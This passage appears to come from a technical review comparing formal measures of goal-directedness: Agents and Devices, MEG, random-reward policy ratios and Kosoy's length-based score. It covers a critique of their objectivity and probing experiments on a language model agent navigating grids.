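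These results depend on which hypotheses are in each class and how much weight each one gets. If we gave half of the devices' probability to the rule "stay where you are", the odds for Stay would change from about 5 to 1 in favour of an agent to about 46 to 1 in favour of a device.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react to the last move and to what is in the next cell, while their agents have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table shows their results converted to bits. A path with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to describe, so a lower number means a better prediction, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the better predictor.

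| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Guessing at random between four moves takes 2 bits per step, so the agent account of the path in circles is worse than guessing. The slow route to a balloon still looks like an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without this, the agent account would have needed 132.9 bits, more than the device account. They chose these paths to illustrate the method and leave open how well it matches human judgements.

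Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version in which devices are computer programs, and a program of length L has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A program that takes a goal and plans for it is also a device, so any agent can be described as a device by adding the fixed length of the planner. That added length limits how strong the evidence for an agent can get, however long we watch. They suggest also penalising devices for running time, which would reduce the weight of devices that plan. But agents would not be penalised for planning, so everything might look like an agent. To counter this, they suggest penalising longer utility functions more heavily too.

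### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the number of bits by which supposing a goal improves our predictions of a system's decisions. (They use natural logarithms, and the figures here are converted to bits.)

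To make predictions from a utility function, we also need to know how competent the system is. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. In a Markov decision process, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

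where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s and β measures competence. If β is 0, the policy is random, and as β grows, it approaches the best policy. Q takes into account that the agent's later choices will also be partly random. With k options at each decision, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max_β E_π Σ [log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/k)],

where the sum is over decisions and E_π is the average when the system follows π.

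For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β predicts exactly this, and the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

To compute the score, an algorithm starts with a guess for β, works backwards from the last decision to find Q, and compares the expected utility of the real policy with that of the predicted one. It raises β if the real policy does better and lowers it if the real policy does worse. This leads to the best β because prediction accuracy has only one peak as β varies. If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts that too, for example by training a neural network to represent it. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the score.

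MacDermott and colleagues prove four properties:

- Changing the scale or origin of the utility function does not change the score.
- The score is never negative. It is 0 for a policy that chooses at random, and reaches its maximum when the policy is the only best one or the only worst one.
- The score is 0 if the system's decisions can't affect the utility.
- If decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome, provided we allow any utility function over each. A system that is goal-directed about next week is therefore also goal-directed about tomorrow.

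Because of the second property, a system that avoids something as consistently as possible scores as high as one that pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

### The choice of candidate goals

In the test world, every decision has three options, so perfect prediction improves on random guessing by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per decision. Suppose each move earns a fixed reward that depends only on the place it leads to. Since the agent can reach every place from every other, its current place doesn't affect which move is best. The model therefore predicts the same mix of destinations from everywhere, and its best prediction matches how often the agent goes to each place. Circuit goes to each place a third of the time, so no reward of this kind predicts its moves better than random guessing.

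The table gives the score per decision over 30 moves for three classes of goals.

| Behaviour | Reward for C only | Any rewards for places | Any rewards for moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Detour | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.58 |
| Visit | 0.41 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Circuit | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Stay | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Stay and Visit score above 0 for a reward at C because they go there less often than chance, so their scores would be negative in the signed version. If rewards can depend on moves, Circuit's score rises from the lowest possible to the highest. Visit still scores below the maximum, because no such reward makes it the only optimum. If rewards could also change with time, all five would get the highest score.

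MacDermott and colleagues recognise that any policy that doesn't choose at random is fully goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow a rich enough class of utility functions, just as any policy is optimal for some history utility. They avoid this trivial result by considering only utilities over other variables, such as states, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. A system can also score low only because we left out the variable its goal concerns. They therefore treat the score as the evidence for a goal that a set of variables provides, and a low score as a lack of such evidence, not as evidence that there is no goal.

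The score also depends on which states the system visits. "Always go to A" and "always stay put" both score 1.58 because they produce the same path, although only the first would return to A if someone moved the agent. Two policies that differ in only one state can also have very different scores. For example, two policies might both go from B to C and from C to B, but one stays at A while the other goes from A to B. With rewards for places, the first scores 1.58 per decision and the second scores about 0.58, because the second spends all its time alternating between B and C. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation and measuring again might separate real goals from accidental ones, but they leave this for later work.

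Their experiments used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. In one experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and measured agents that followed the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | Bits, using the true reward | Bits, best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | 24.2 | 48.5 |
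| 4 | 27.3 | 51.1 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The scores in the last column stay high because the agents went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that behaviour better than the true reward does. In the first row, the true reward scored higher than anything the search found, so the search can miss the highest-scoring utility function.

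In the other experiment, agents chose at random some of the time. With 10% random moves, the true reward scored only 3.5 bits, while the best utility found scored 37.7 bits. This is probably because the model assigns lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, whereas these agents made mistakes just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

### Comparing policies with those for random goals

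Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require a candidate goal. It compares two ways of generating a policy. One chooses a policy completely at random, while the other chooses a reward function at random and finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

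Each of the 27 stationary policies in the test world has a probability of 1/27 under the first method. If the random rewards are for places, the optimal policy always goes straight to the best place, so "always go to A", "always go to B" and "always go to C" each have a probability of 1/3 and a score of 9. The other 24 policies score 0. Unlike MEG, this measure distinguishes "always go to A" from "always stay put", because it depends on what the agent would do in places it never visits. But two of the three policies that produce Direct also score 0, as do Detour and Circuit.

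When rewards are assigned to moves, every policy is optimal for some rewards, so none scores 0. If the agent considers only the next reward, all 27 policies are equally likely to be optimal, and each scores 1.

In larger worlds, the ratio is too hard to compute directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to the policy having come from a random reward, the estimated score is p/(1 − p). They also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero for most states or moves. These are a simple kind of goal, and policies for them may have to account for later consequences.

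One test used 10,000 small generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Half were paired with an optimal policy and the rest with a randomly chosen one. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that stayed less often, and that passed through states with more ways out, were more likely to be optimal, which fits the theorems about keeping options open. However, the classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones.

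In another test, Xu and Rivera took policies trained to play a taxi game and, wherever an action left the state unchanged, replaced it with probability one half by an action that moved the taxi. The classifier rated these altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. It therefore seems to have learned that optimal policies tend to keep moving, rather than how to recognise the pursuit of a goal. Xu and Rivera call the results of these tests inconclusive.

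They also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, scoring each version on one word fragment per text, on ten, or on all of them. A classifier given the models' internal activity could usually rank the versions by how sparse their training signal had been, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the training method affects the models' internal activity, but not that models scored on fewer fragments are more goal-directed.

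### Short goals and long policies

Vanessa Kosoy's measure, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes, looks for goals that are much simpler than the behaviour they explain. In the form that Xu and Rivera give, the score of a policy π is roughly

g(π) = max over u of [length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π on u − length of u].

Length here is the size in bits of the shortest program, and the length of u includes the bits needed to specify the agent's prior beliefs. If a goal takes 100 bits to state and no policy shorter than 1,000 bits achieves it as well as π, the score is at least 900.

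This excludes the utility function that rewards a policy for following itself, because that function is about as long as the policy and the difference is close to zero. A long table of random actions should therefore have a low score, though Kosoy has only conjectured a general result of this kind. The goal must be both simple and hard to achieve with a short policy, whereas Fernandez's reply to Shah compared the lengths of predictions.

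The score can't be higher than the length of the policy itself, since π is one of the policies that do at least as well as π. All five behaviours in the test world are very short. Even picking one from a plain list of the 27 stationary policies takes fewer than five bits, so the measure can't usefully distinguish Direct from Circuit. The measure is better suited to finding sophisticated agents than to deciding whether a simple system has a goal.

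AIXI is at the other extreme. It is an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximises expected reward. Its score is infinite because no program can match it.

Counting only a program's length has the same weakness as the general version of *Agents and Devices*. In a finite game with known rules and a known opponent, a short program can find the best move by searching every line of play, however long the search takes. Because that program is short, a perfect player would have a low score for the goal of winning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expects to replace length with a measure that also counts computation.

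Kosoy also hopes to infer an agent's utility function from its policy, by looking for the functions that give the policy the highest score. There may be no definite answer for a rock, but the answer might become nearly unique for very capable agents. The first precise version of this conjecture was false, but Kosoy suggests others may be true.

### Is the measurement objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every behaviour is equally good for getting cheese there, so they argue that any mouse would count as pursuing it. But MEG gives all these mice a score of 0, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and this seems right.

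Defenders have a harder problem in deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, any food or anything yellow. Defenders can test some of these possibilities by offering the mouse a yellow block or a piece of bread. They can also compare the scores of narrow and wide goals, as MacDermott and colleagues did with the cliff. But the tests can never distinguish between goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation tried.

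The measures are also harder to compute when agents interact. If two mice are looking for cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This limits where we can apply the measures, but does not by itself make them less objective.

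Looking inside a system may not show whether a goal explains its behaviour either. A mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow", and different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. To illustrate this second problem, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, though they admit that the choice of classifier could be responsible. The experiment examined only raw weights, and a network's activity while it works on a task may be easier to interpret.

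Their main argument is that goal attribution is already not objective under Dennett's approach. If attributing a goal to a system means only that the goal helps predict its behaviour, several goals can be equally legitimate, and a measure shows how well a model fits the system rather than a property of the system alone. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* likewise holds that we can measure agency only relative to a frame of reference.

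Defenders can accept this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to the candidate goals. Such a measure shows that maximising some utility function approximates the behaviour well, without establishing that this function is the agent's own. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but observers who agree on the frame measure the same speed. Similarly, anyone who uses rewards for places will get 0 for Circuit, and anyone who uses rewards for moves will get 1.58.

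The comparison with speed is limited because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but no rule converts Circuit's 0 into 1.58. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a score means little unless we know the class of goals used to calculate it. They mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. For safety, they would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

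### Looking inside a language model agent

An agent can also score low on a behavioural measure because it lacks the ability to reach a goal, even if it has the goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that addresses this. They first test what a language model can do, then compare its performance with the best that those abilities allow. A model that fails because it can't carry out one of the steps is therefore not scored as lacking the goal.

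In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also try to identify what the agent believes about its surroundings. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time, with the whole grid shown as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open spaces to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Its accuracy was 100% in open grids and 67% in mazes.

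Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against some other explanations, such as a tendency to head towards one corner. The model also succeeded every time on a task with an intermediate step, fetching a key to unlock a door.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the goal in the instructions explains most but not all of the behaviour.

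They then used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Before the model started to reason, a probe could identify the contents of about 70% of squares. It nearly always labelled the goal's square correctly, but often labelled nearby squares as the goal too. Its best estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The model therefore seems to have a rough internal map of its own position and the goal's.

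A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's own map. On average, 58% of the wrong moves were right on the map that the probe recovered, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from poor maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Chance could account for part of this figure. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right. Chance could also account for part of their finding that the maps explain more moves if they allow several possible positions for the agent and the goal, because more moves then count as correct.

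Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% by chance. Longer plans were easier to predict before reasoning, when the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. Information about the grid also became harder to read from the model after reasoning, which suggests that the model had shifted from representing the overall layout to representing its next step.

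A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time, at the positions where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's choices. Its choices changed only when they replaced all the layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. So they have not yet shown that the map they can read is the one that guides the agent.
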